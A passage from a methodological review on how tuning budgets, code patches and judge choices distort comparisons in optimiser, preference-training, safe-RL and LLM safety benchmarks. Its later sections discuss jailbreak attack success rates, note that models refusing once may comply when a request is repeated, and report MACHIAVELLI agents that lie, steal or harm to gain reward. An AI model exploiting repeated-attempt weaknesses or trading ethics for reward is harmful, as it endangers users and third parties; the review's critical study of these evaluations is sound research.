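where φ is the normal density. For 20 tries, e(n) is about 1.87.

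Now take two identical methods with mean 50 and s = 4.

| Settings tried | Expected best, in units of s above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 54.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 57.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 60.0 |

If a method and its baseline have the same distribution of scores, but the method gets 20 tries and the baseline gets a single randomly drawn setting, the method will appear about 7.5 points better on average. It will also win with probability 20/21, or about 95 percent, because each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest and 20 of them belong to the method. Giving the baseline five tries cuts the expected gap to 2.8 points.

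Rerunning the winning setting with new random seeds removes only part of this gap, because scores vary with both the quality of the settings and luck. If each contributes half the variance, the rerun would score about 53.7 on average. Another laboratory would also find the remaining 3.7 points, but they come from the settings, not the algorithm.

Real baselines rarely use random settings. A published default may be better than a random draw, which shrinks the false gain, or it may have been chosen for a quite different task, which can increase the gain. Measuring the effect in a particular case requires retuning the baseline, because the calculation shows only how large the effect can be.

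### Retuned baselines in language modelling

An early case concerned the LSTM, a 1990s neural network that reads text one step at a time. By 2017, papers on several newer designs had reported better results on standard language-modelling tests. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned old and new designs with the same large-scale automatic search. The standard LSTM then beat the newer models and set new records on two of the tests.

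The most detailed recent study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), is about optimisers for pretraining language models. AdamW is the usual choice, and many papers claim that a new optimiser is 1.4 to 2 times as fast, where twice as fast means reaching the same loss with half as much training text. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that many of these papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW nearly twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

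They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals in the same way. For each optimiser they varied one setting at a time over a grid, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. In one AdamW example, a longer warm-up (the phase in which the learning rate rises from zero) and smaller batches lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. They ran the full search for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For larger runs they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters they mostly predicted the best values from a fitted formula.

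No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were about 1.1 times as fast. A claimed 50 percent saving in training text therefore shrinks to at most 29 percent on small models and about 9 percent on the largest. The 9 percent saving did not measurably improve the model's abilities. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the largest model scored 67.15 when trained with AdamW and 66.98 when trained with Muon, a leading rival.

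Wen and colleagues note that, of the original claims, the 1.4-times speedup for an optimiser called Soap came closest to what they measured. Soap's developers had tuned AdamW separately. Sophia's developers had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data. This made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low and left AdamW a weak baseline despite the tuning. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

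The best weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero) was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same settings for both would not have been fairer.

Equal tuning also does not guarantee that two studies agree. A concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimisers AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead of Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 0.1 million tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million, and AdEMAMix and Mars are especially good at averaging out the noise of small batches. This explanation comes from one side of the disagreement and rests on what Wen and colleagues call an initial investigation. It is plausible, though, and would mean that the better optimiser depends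 on the hardware, since only large batches make full use of many chips.

### Preference training

Preference training is closer to alignment. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a human or a model preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a reward model on these pairs and then trains the language model against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and minimises

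−log σ(β (r_w − r_l)),

where σ is the logistic function, and r_w and r_l are scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. Each score is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since preference training began. The hyperparameter β sets how strongly a given difference in scores counts. Many variants of DPO have followed, most with a claim to beat it.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of these algorithms, tuning each with the same search over at least 24 settings (at least six values of β and four learning rates). Most of the reported advantages disappeared. On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, a GPT-4o judge preferred the outputs of seven methods to the reference summaries between 90.2 and 92.6 percent of the time, and those of the eighth 87.2 percent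 of the time.

One difference did survive, between pairwise and pointwise methods. DPO and three other methods are pairwise: they only try to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. The remaining four are pointwise and push one score up and the other down separately. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods won between 19.0 and 21.5 percent of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, and the pointwise methods won between 13.5 and 17.3 percent. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this one separates the scores best, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. The same pattern appeared with a different 7-billion-parameter model, but not clearly with the smaller model.

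Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each method's three best configurations to reduce the effect of lucky settings. At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise method still beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2, another test of instruction following. The gaps between pairwise methods are mostly small compared with their uncertainty, so these results give little support to a claim that another pairwise method beats DPO.

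Running the same tuning search on all eight methods required changing two of them, ORPO and ASFT, which originally had no β and combined imitation and preference training in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues split the stages and added β. In an initial comparison on AlpacaEval 2, the original single-stage ORPO scored 14.8 percent after tuning, compared with 23.4 for DPO, and splitting the stages alone raised ORPO to 24.1. Most of ORPO's improvement is therefore due to redesign, and the ORPO in the final ranking differs somewhat from the published one.

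The study covers only training on a fixed set of preference pairs. It leaves out PPO, the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it cannot show how DPO compares with a well-tuned version of the approach DPO was meant to replace.

### Is the Lagrangian baseline weak or badly set?

In safe RL, the standard baseline is a Lagrangian method, and its reputation varies from paper to paper. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports that its new controller cuts safety violations by up to 74 percent and average costs by up to 67 percent. Against that, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level in CRAX, the fast benchmark suite described earlier, more than any of the other methods Tomilin and colleagues tested. ("Up to" also picks out the largest of several reductions, which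 is another case of reporting the best of n.)

The multiplier's learning rate, η, could produce either impression. In a code example from the *Lagrangian Methods* documentation of SafePO, a safe RL library, the multiplier λ starts at 0.001, η is 0.035, and the assumed episode cost is 50 against a limit of 25. The example divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). The table applies the usual update of λ to this example with three learning rates.

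| η | λ after one update | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0035 | 0.09 | 8 percent |
| 0.035 | 0.88 | 47 percent |
| 0.35 | 8.75 | 90 percent |

At the highest rate, cost suddenly dominates the agent's objective. If the agent then avoids every hazard, its cost falls to 0 and the next update lowers λ by 8.75, almost to its starting value, so the agent becomes unsafe again. At the lowest rate, λ needs about ten times as many updates to reach the same level, and the agent exceeds the cost limit in the meantime. Ji and colleagues describe both failures in their guide to Safety-Gymnasium's settings, and OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large starting value or learning rate may lead to low reward and a small one to violations.

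Papers differ on how serious this problem is. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) varied η on a speed-limit task and a driving simulator and found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to it. The same paper proposes a rival method and found that this method's own penalty setting was harmless once it was large enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* found that the update was stable and effective when the rate was low enough.

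Copying η from another paper is also risky. The 2022 evaluation used 0.00001, SafePO's example uses 0.035, and CRAX uses 3. Some of this difference comes from units. CRAX measures cost per step, so in an episode of 1,000 steps its value of 3 corresponds to 0.003 per unit of episode cost. Codebases can also differ in how often they update λ. A group that used 3 in a program that measures cost per episode would get a baseline that oscillates wildly, even though the value came from a published paper.

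In a EurIPS workshop paper, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested whether updating the multiplier λ automatically is worthwhile. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with λ fixed at one of roughly 25 values, using ten seeds for each, and picked the value at which cost met the limit of 25. This best λ differed between tasks, and larger values gave less reward, so a fixed multiplier needs a new search for every task.

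With η at 0.035 throughout, the automatic update matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and earned more reward on the other two. One setting of the automatic method therefore did at least as well as the best of about 25 settings of the manual one, which is good evidence that the ordinary Lagrangian baseline can be dependable on tasks like these. Spoor and colleagues never varied η, however, so the results do not show how much it matters. Training had also not fully converged on one of the two tasks where the update did better.

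They also compared the ordinary update with PID control, which Stooke and colleagues had proposed to reduce oscillation and had found more robust to hyperparameters. The table gives the share of training steps that violated the limit after the agent first reached it.

| Task | Ordinary update | PID control |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
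| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning and does not work as a drop-in replacement. But they tried only one PID configuration, and it had no derivative term. By the formulas in their paper, a cost 25 above the limit raises λ by 0.875 in one ordinary update, while the integral term of their PID controller adds only 0.0025. A controller this slow might never raise λ enough on the Goal task. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against PID control, although it shows how badly a plausible-looking configuration can fail. In CRAX, with other settings, PID control violated the limit less during training than the ordinary update on every easy-level task where either violated it.

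### What tuning did to the CRAX ranking

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates in CRAX. Across the 24 combinations of task and level, P3O had the highest reward among safe agents 8 times, FOCOPS 6 times and PPO-Lagrangian twice. These results come from one base configuration, which follows the defaults of Brax, an older simulation library. The researchers say those defaults suited unconstrained running rather than safe navigation.

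They then ran a sweep on three easy-level tasks, varying one hyperparameter at a time with three seeds per setting. The sweep of general training settings covered 11 configurations of PPO-Lagrangian and 9 of FOCOPS, which has no clipping parameter to vary. The table compares the base configuration with the best one that kept cost below 25.

| Reward | PPO-Lagrangian, base | FOCOPS, base | PPO-Lagrangian, best | FOCOPS, best |
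|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| Point Push | 25.3 | 50.3 | 81.2 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 | 112.9 | 117.3 | 116.8 |

With the base settings, FOCOPS leads by 3, 25 and 75 points. After similar tuning, it has no lead on two tasks and trails by 31 points on the third. On Point Push, lowering PPO's clip ε from 0.3 to 0.1, which restricts each policy update more tightly, was enough by itself. The same change raised P3O from about 34 and PPO with PID control from about 31 to more than 81, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

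A separate sweep of safety-specific settings, with longer training, raised FOCOPS to 71.2 on Point Push and 131.0 on Reacher Reach. Its best result on Point Push is still below PPO-Lagrangian's, but it may keep a modest lead on Reacher Reach. The sweep supports the conclusion that no method dominates and suggests that the number of wins with the base settings is a poor guide to how the methods compare at their best.

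In CRAX, the setting most likely to produce a weak Lagrangian baseline is an ordinary PPO setting unrelated to safety. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier mattered less than expected from its reputation. A tenfold increase in η, which controls how quickly the multiplier reacts, changed reward on Point Goal from 34.5 to 34.1 and left cost at the limit. Reward changed more on the other two tasks. On Reacher Reach, it fell from 56.8 to 40.6 and cost rose to 28.3. The sweep covered three values of η, all at or above the base value, so it did not test a multiplier that reacts too slowly.

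### How many seeds a tuned comparison needs

Three seeds per setting give an imprecise estimate of a method's score. Tomilin and colleagues trained their eight baselines 20 times on each of the eight easy-level tasks and calculated 95 percent confidence intervals from different numbers of runs. Averaged over methods and tasks, the half-width of the interval was about 90 percent of the mean score with 2 seeds, 40 percent with 3 and 22 percent with 5. With 10 seeds, it was about 5 percent on the easiest tasks but still 30 percent on the hardest.

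An interval can also be narrow by chance. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, both of which were in the three-seed sweep, the interval was narrower with 3 seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. PPO-Lagrangian's base configuration averaged 56.8 on Reacher Reach in the longer sweep but 100.2 in the main results, which used ten seeds and the same amount of training. Unless reward was measured differently in the two sets of results, seed noise on this task is larger than most of the effects the sweep was meant to detect, including that of η.

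When runs are noisy, tuning inflates the score of the chosen setting. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Choosing the best setting from one run each inflates its score by 7.5 points on average, and choosing from averages of five runs inflates it by 3.3. This applies to tuned baselines too, so the "best" columns above are probably somewhat too high for both methods. Researchers can correct this with little extra compute by running the chosen setting again with new seeds and reporting only those runs.

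### Is a method that needs no tuning better?

Equal tuning may be the wrong standard. If PPO-Lagrangian works well only with the right clip setting and FOCOPS works with almost any setting, that is a real difference between the methods, and comparing their best scores hides it. Tuning also costs money, and Wen and colleagues could not afford a full search for every optimiser on their largest models, which were tiny by commercial standards. The objection is even stronger for physical robots, because each setting tried means training another agent, which may hit things as it learns.

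The CRAX sweep allows a rough test of this argument. Suppose a user draws general training settings at random from the sweep and keeps the one with the highest reward. These are the expected rewards, calculated from the published averages and ignoring small differences in cost.

| Settings tried | Point Push: PPO-Lagrangian | Point Push: FOCOPS | Reacher Reach: PPO-Lagrangian | Reacher Reach: FOCOPS |
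|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 46 | 56 | 100 |
| 2 | 53 | 50 | 76 | 113 |
| 5 | 73 | 52 | 103 | 116 |

The objection is right for Reacher Reach, where FOCOPS is far better for a user with one try and PPO-Lagrangian approaches it only after several. On Point Push, FOCOPS's advantage disappears with the second try, and PPO-Lagrangian is clearly the better choice for a user who can make five. These results come from two tasks, three seeds and a hand-picked list of settings, so they illustrate the trade-off more than they measure it. But they show that the better method may depend on the tuning budget.

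A paper that compares a tuned new method with an untuned baseline gives no evidence that the new method is robust to its settings, because it never runs that method untuned. Good results with default settings may also come from hidden tuning, since the method's developers probably chose the defaults on the same benchmark. To show an advantage, the developers would have to fix both methods' defaults on one group of tasks, then run both methods unchanged on tasks not used to choose the defaults. They would also have to search both methods' settings with the same procedure and plot the expected best score against the number of tries, using new seeds for the final runs. In safe RL, the plot should include the harm done during the search.

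If the new method leads after one tuning trial but the baseline has caught up by twenty, the paper can claim that its method needs less tuning, but not that it reaches a higher reward at the same cost. Needing less tuning may still be very valuable to users.

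## How far do patches and scoring changes move the safety scores of language models?

A finished language model's safety score depends on the code that sends it requests and the judge that labels its answers, and researchers change both. Safety tests of such models usually involve no training, so a bad learning rate can't weaken the baseline. There is much better evidence on how changing the judge affects scores than on how repairing the code does.

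### How many safety benchmarks run as published

Chu and colleagues' March 2026 audit covered every benchmark they could find on three risks: jailbreaks, hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). The 31 benchmarks appeared between November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and November 2024, and 27 of them had a public code repository. Two doctoral researchers, one senior and one junior, independently followed each repository's instructions and stopped if the code still didn't run after four hours. The manual work took over 220 hours. When the two researchers got different results, Chu and colleagues recorded the better one.

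These counts follow from the percentages in the audit.

| Outcome | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Hallucination | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran unmodified | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Ran only after changes | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Did not run | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| No public code to run | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Of the 31 benchmarks, 39 percent ran unmodified and 68 percent ran at all, so about 29 percent ran only after patching. Chu and colleagues also write that 61 percent of repositories "require modifications before they can run", but that figure covers everything outside the 39 percent, including the three benchmarks that never ran and the seven with no code to run. The most useful figure for how often a working safety benchmark has needed a patch is 9 of the 21 that ran, or 43 percent.

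An ordinary user would probably have to patch more often than this, since both testers knew the field and only the better result counted. But a benchmark that ran without changes when released also counts as needing them if a later library update broke it. The most common problems were mismatched library versions and file paths that did not exist on the testers' machine. Correcting a path is unlikely to affect a score, but changing a library version might.

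Choosing a popular benchmark does little to ensure good code. Citation rates correlated strongly with the prominence of a benchmark's best-known author, but not significantly with standard measures of code quality. Papers whose code ran unmodified were cited more than papers with no accessible code. Chu and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between benchmarks that ran unmodified and those that needed changes, although with groups this small they could easily have missed one.

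### Two repairs of the same failure

In one case from the audit, the two testers patched the same failures differently. Of the 27 repositories, 21 send requests through OpenAI's Python library, whose version 1.0.0 replaced the old way of calling a model with a new one. Six of the 21 have version problems. Four use the old calls without stating which version they need, and the other two mix old and new calls, so no single version of the library can run them.

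One tester followed OpenAI's migration guide and rewrote the calls. The other kept the benchmark's calls and either wrote a wrapper to translate them or altered the library itself. Both got working code, and both could have published results under the benchmark's usual name.

Chu and colleagues did not measure whether such repairs change scores. They cite user reports that different versions of the library can return different answers to the same prompt with the same random seed, but this is weak evidence. A repair could change scores if, for example, 10 of 200 requests time out. Suppose one repair resends them and gets 10 refusals, while another records 10 empty answers. A judge that checks for refusal phrases would count the empty answers as compliance, so the attack success rate would be 5 points higher with the second repair. A judge that checks for harmful content would give both the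 same score.

### Measured effects of small code differences

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of code differences that a careful researcher might introduce without thinking them important. They ran one standard automated attack against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six setups.

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, strict input filter, 16-bit numbers | 0.77 |
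| Chat template from the Hugging Face library instead | 0.85 |
| Input filter from a public code library instead | 0.78 |
| Input filter that allows a wider range of characters | 0.73 |
| 8-bit numbers instead | 0.71 |
| No system message | 0.47 |

A chat template is the markup that tells a model where each message starts and ends, and a system message contains standing instructions. Both templates in the table are reasonable choices, but switching between them changes the score by 8 points, and removing the system message changes it by 30. The filter from the public library has a known fault, letting through some inputs that no user could send, but it changed the score by only 1 point. So whether a code difference is a mistake is a poor guide to how much it changes the score.

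Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues note that safety datasets commonly have only 100 to 500 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.42 to 0.58. Chance is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap. But all six results concern one attack on one model, and none comes from repairing a broken benchmark, so they indicate how much a patch could change scores without establishing the typical effect.

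### One set of outputs, three judges

Changing the judge can have a far larger effect. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the outputs in three ways.

- Keyword matching counts an output as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, gives each output a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.
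- A language model, Qwen3-30B, follows the scoring instructions of the benchmark StrongREJECT. It decides whether the output is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is.

With r = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and ratings s and c from 1 to 5, the StrongREJECT score is

(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8,

and Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success. An answer rated 3 for both qualities scores exactly 0.5 and fails. One more point on either rating brings it to 0.625, and it passes.

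The table gives average success rates over the three models, with letters in place of the methods' names.

| Method | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| B | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| C | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Method A ranks first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. Its count falls from 144 successes in 150 cases to 4, a drop too large to plausibly be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues found a likely reason when they read 50 of the method's outputs from one model, Vicuna. In 31 of them, the model had restated the request instead of answering it. Keyword matching counts such an output as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it would not help anyone commit a crime.

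The classifier scores method A far higher than the language-model judge does, but scores method B far lower. A reader therefore cannot correct for the choice of judge by treating one as stricter than the other, because any conversion between their scores would have to be different for each method.

Nguyen and colleagues state that all three judges worked from the same outputs, but the thesis behind the paper does not fully specify which outputs each judge received. Some methods produced several answers per request. Keyword matching counted a request as a success if any answer passed, and the language-model judge effectively did the same by using the highest score. But the classifier scored only one answer, which a separate program chose, so its results partly reflect that program's choices.

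Nobody has validated the language-model judge in this setting either. StrongREJECT reports accuracy checks on its own judge, but those checks no longer apply once the model inside it is replaced. Qwen3-30B also helped write the prompts for method C, which has the highest average score from that judge. Given what the outputs contained, 2.7 percent is probably much closer to the truth for method A than 96.0 percent, but the third column as a whole is not a set of correct answers.

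### How the number of attempts changes a ranking

Success within one attempt is not comparable with success within many, even with a perfect judge, as the example from Chouldechova and colleagues showed. Nguyen and colleagues measured how this affects the ranking of two methods on Vicuna. They used the language-model judge throughout and changed only how many answers each method could collect and how it organised its attempts.

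| Method | Original rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| B | 32% (one answer) | 66% (five answers) |
| D | 64% (five searches, up to 25 answers) | 16% (one search, up to five answers) |

Method D's 32-point lead became a 50-point lead for method B. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version once and do not claim statistical significance. But even the smaller lead is more than three standard errors for samples of 50, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance in which requests they used.

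The revised rules limit both methods to five answers each, which seems fairer. Method D also lost four of its five starting points, however, so the result does not show how much of its drop comes from having fewer answers. The two methods may also still use different amounts of computing, because method D uses the model to revise its prompts and check for refusals as well.

Converting a one-attempt score into a five-attempt score requires the success rate for each request, which papers rarely publish. If method B had a 32 percent chance on every request, five independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.68⁵, or 85 percent. The measured rate was 66 percent, perhaps because some requests are much easier than others, so extra attempts often go to requests on which the method almost never succeeds.

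Extra attempts also raise the score without a jailbreak, as Chouldechova and colleagues had found with the same model. In the main test, Llama 2's compliance rate on the 50 unaltered requests was zero under all three judges. When Nguyen and colleagues had it answer each request 100 times at an ordinary sampling setting, the share of requests with at least one answer judged compliant rose to 100 percent under keyword matching, 80 percent under the classifier and 50 percent under the language-model judge. Reading the outputs by hand gave an informal estimate of about 42 percent.

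Part of this rise may come from judge errors, since every additional answer is another chance for a false positive, as Beyer and colleagues point out. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, it has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one of 100. The manual estimate suggests that much of the 50 percent is real, but it rests on one person's subjective criteria. If the estimate is roughly right, a model that refuses a request once may still comply when someone repeats it, so a test with one attempt can make a model look safer than it is in use.

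Reporting only a method's best setting also distorts the results. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found one case in which the best of 36 settings scored 81 percent and the average was 16 percent.

### The standards of 2024

Three projects tried to standardise jailbreak tests in 2024. HarmBench supplied 400 requests and a classifier to judge the answers. JailbreakBench offered a common evaluation framework and a public archive of model outputs. StrongREJECT based its requests on rules that several AI developers shared. Its judge scored how useful the answers were rather than whether the model refused, in response to evidence that poor judges were inflating published success rates.

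Later papers often departed from these settings. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts from larger datasets, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. Some groups used HarmBench's judge, while others used StrongREJECT's, trained their own or wrote new instructions for a general-purpose model, and a few did not describe their judge. The permitted length of answers also varied, although the HarmBench team had already shown that length affects the score. Beyer and colleagues give examples rather than a count, so the share of papers that kept to a published standard is unknown.

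Researchers had understandable reasons to depart from the standards. One widely used attack needs 256,000 passes through the model for each request, which makes a full benchmark expensive for a university group. Beyer and colleagues also report that researchers find the shared toolkits inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and cannot count on anyone to maintain them. Definitions of a successful jailbreak have also become stricter, which improves new results but makes them harder to compare with old ones. Testing on a small subset of prompts saves one group computing but creates more work for others, who must rerun the older methods on the same prompts to make a fair comparison.

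Even when researchers follow a standard faithfully, their results are not comparable with those from a different standard. Beyer and colleagues had HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's judges score the same 5.27 million outputs. The gap between the two judges varied, with biases of up to 25 percent for specific attacks and up to 24 percent across models. The four models in the second comparison all derive from Mistral 7B, so the choice of judge can favour one model over another even when they are closely related. The disagreement does not show which judge is right, but it means that a defence scored by one judge and a baseline scored by the other could differ substantially because of the judges alone.

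*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is a newer attempt at a standard, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Maple, Yucel and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests, both unaltered and combined with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent without jailbreaks to 18.65 percent with them. Both halves of the test use the same requests and judges, which removes several of the mismatches described above.

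The judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe, but the paired design limits how much this distorts the measured gap. Rearranging the earlier formula gives a measured rate of f + (t − f)α, where α is the true rate, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. If t and f are the same in both halves, the constant term f cancels and the measured gap is t − f times the true gap. With invented values of t = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the measured gap of 7.6 points would correspond to a true gap of 8.9 points.

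The judges' errors do not cancel out if they differ between the two kinds of output. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without, and Maple and colleagues give the judges' behaviour as one possible explanation. A model may also have learned to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues also had to leave one of their twelve jailbreaks out of the results because the judges could not handle it.

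MLCommons keeps the exact prompts and code private to avoid helping attackers. This also prevents outsiders from making private patches, since they have no code to edit. But other researchers also can't rerun the test, and only approved auditors and trusted researchers can check the underlying records.

### Rankings under different scoring rules

Safety benchmarks other than jailbreak tests also have this problem. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three open-weight models of similar size on five benchmarks: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs for social bias, ToxiGen for recognising hate speech and XSTest for needless refusals. They varied the prompt's wording, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring rule. For most of the benchmarks, a scoring program can either extract an answer from the text the model writes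 or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options.

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 setups put one pair of models in the reverse of their order in most of the others, so which model won depended largely on the setup. In the 12 setups that compared probabilities, the three models always finished in the same order, so a group that used only probabilities would have thought the ranking stable. In the 36 setups with written answers, up to 36 percent differed from the majority on the order of a given pair.

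On XSTest, all six possible orders of the three models appeared across the setups, and five of the six appeared even without the most random sampling setting. These counts include reversals of any size. On a test of 295 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so some reversals may be between models that are practically tied. Li and colleagues also chose the setups by hand from common practice, and the counts do not measure how often published rankings are wrong.

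Li and colleagues then ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on nominally the same tests in three popular evaluation packages. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages measured different things. On TruthfulQA, for example, one compared the probabilities of complete answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions. Li and colleagues could not separate the effects of these causes, but a comparison of scores from different packages would include them all.

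Researchers can alter a benchmark's scoring without misleading readers if they label the change. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same five benchmarks and described four as non-standard variants. Their version of CrowS-Pairs, for instance, has the model choose between two sentences, while the usual scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. They gave the variants their own names and warned that the results do not carry over to the standard protocols.

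### Reporting 30 games out of 134

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text-based adventure games in which an AI agent pursues goals and the software records how often it lies, steals, kills or otherwise causes harm. The main results in the original paper cover 30 games, selected because agents trained to maximise reward behaved badly in them, meaning that points and harm went together. The paper then reports that a reward-maximising agent was less moral than an agent that acted at random.

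Critics object that the selection makes this result nearly inevitable. A simple calculation supports them. If the link between points and harm had an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 across the 134 games, the 30 games with the strongest link would still average about 1.3. The result on 30 games therefore shows that reward and ethics conflict in some games, but not that maximising reward generally makes an agent less ethical.

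The paper states its selection rule in a sentence, but not in enough detail for a reader to repeat the selection. A researcher who wants to reduce harm without losing points needs games in which avoiding harm conflicts with scoring points, and comparing two methods for doing this on the same 30 games is fair. However, results from a subset chosen for its outcome do not support conclusions about all games.

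The second criticism is that the agents had unequal training. The reward-maximising agent trained on each game for 50,000 steps, or about 500 complete plays, and the researchers kept the version with the highest training score. (The code appears to run 16 copies of a game at once, which would make the total about 8,000 plays.) The language models had no practice and saw only the current scene, with no memory of earlier ones. The comparison therefore changes far more than the a in S(a, i, h, E, m), and a difference between the two kinds of agent could come from the method, the practice or the missing memory.

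Many users now treat the subset as the benchmark. Inspect, an evaluation framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, includes a reimplementation of MACHIAVELLI that uses the 30 games. *porting machiavelli to inspect* describes this version, which differs slightly in method from the original because it presents choices through Inspect's own multiple-choice system.

While rewriting the code, the developer noticed a scoring rule that they could not find in the paper. If a model's output contains no usable choice, the program picks one at random. MACHIAVELLI scales its scores so that a random agent gets 100, and lower harm scores are better. If a model would score 60 on its own choices but gives an unusable answer on a quarter of its moves, its score would rise to roughly 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 100 = 70, even though its own choices were no worse. The true effect would differ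 somewhat because a random move changes what happens later in the game. Some models may trigger the rule often. The developer noticed that one small Claude model almost always began its output with a statement that it needed to think, despite instructions to output only a number.

### When the audit fails too

Some researchers test a benchmark by editing its questions. A change in formatting should not affect a model's score, but a change in what the question asks usually should. *SafetyRepro* applied this kind of audit to the same five benchmarks with two models. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) then reported faults in the team's own software, sorting them into five kinds of failure with seven examples.

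| What the numbers suggested | What had happened |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA and BBQ scores did not react to new labels on the answer options | The edits never reached the program that scored the answers |
| A model's TruthfulQA score depended on formatting | The program could read only 44 percent of the answers and marked the rest wrong |
| A model scored 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, which looked like excellent fairness | The program had marked the stereotyped sentences as correct |
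| A model had a perfect score on TruthfulQA | The correct answers always came first |
| ToxiGen scores did not react to rewording at all | The program usually could not find either of its two labels and fell back on the more common one |
| A ToxiGen result was extremely uncertain | The program had resampled original and edited questions separately, although they belonged in pairs |
| BBQ scores did not react to swapping demographic groups | The code worked, but a fair model should not react, so the result could mean a fair model or a broken test |

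None of these failures crashed the program, and several produced numbers that would have looked reasonable in a paper. The CrowS-Pairs error is especially serious because it reversed the meaning of the score, so the model with the strongest preference for stereotypes would have looked like the fairest.

A check designed to find the first failure also missed it. The team had repaired the code that displayed the edited questions, and in a check of that code, only 0.2 percent of these edits on TruthfulQA and 1.8 percent on BBQ appeared to have no effect. But the scoring program built its questions in a different file, which nobody had updated, so it lost every edit.

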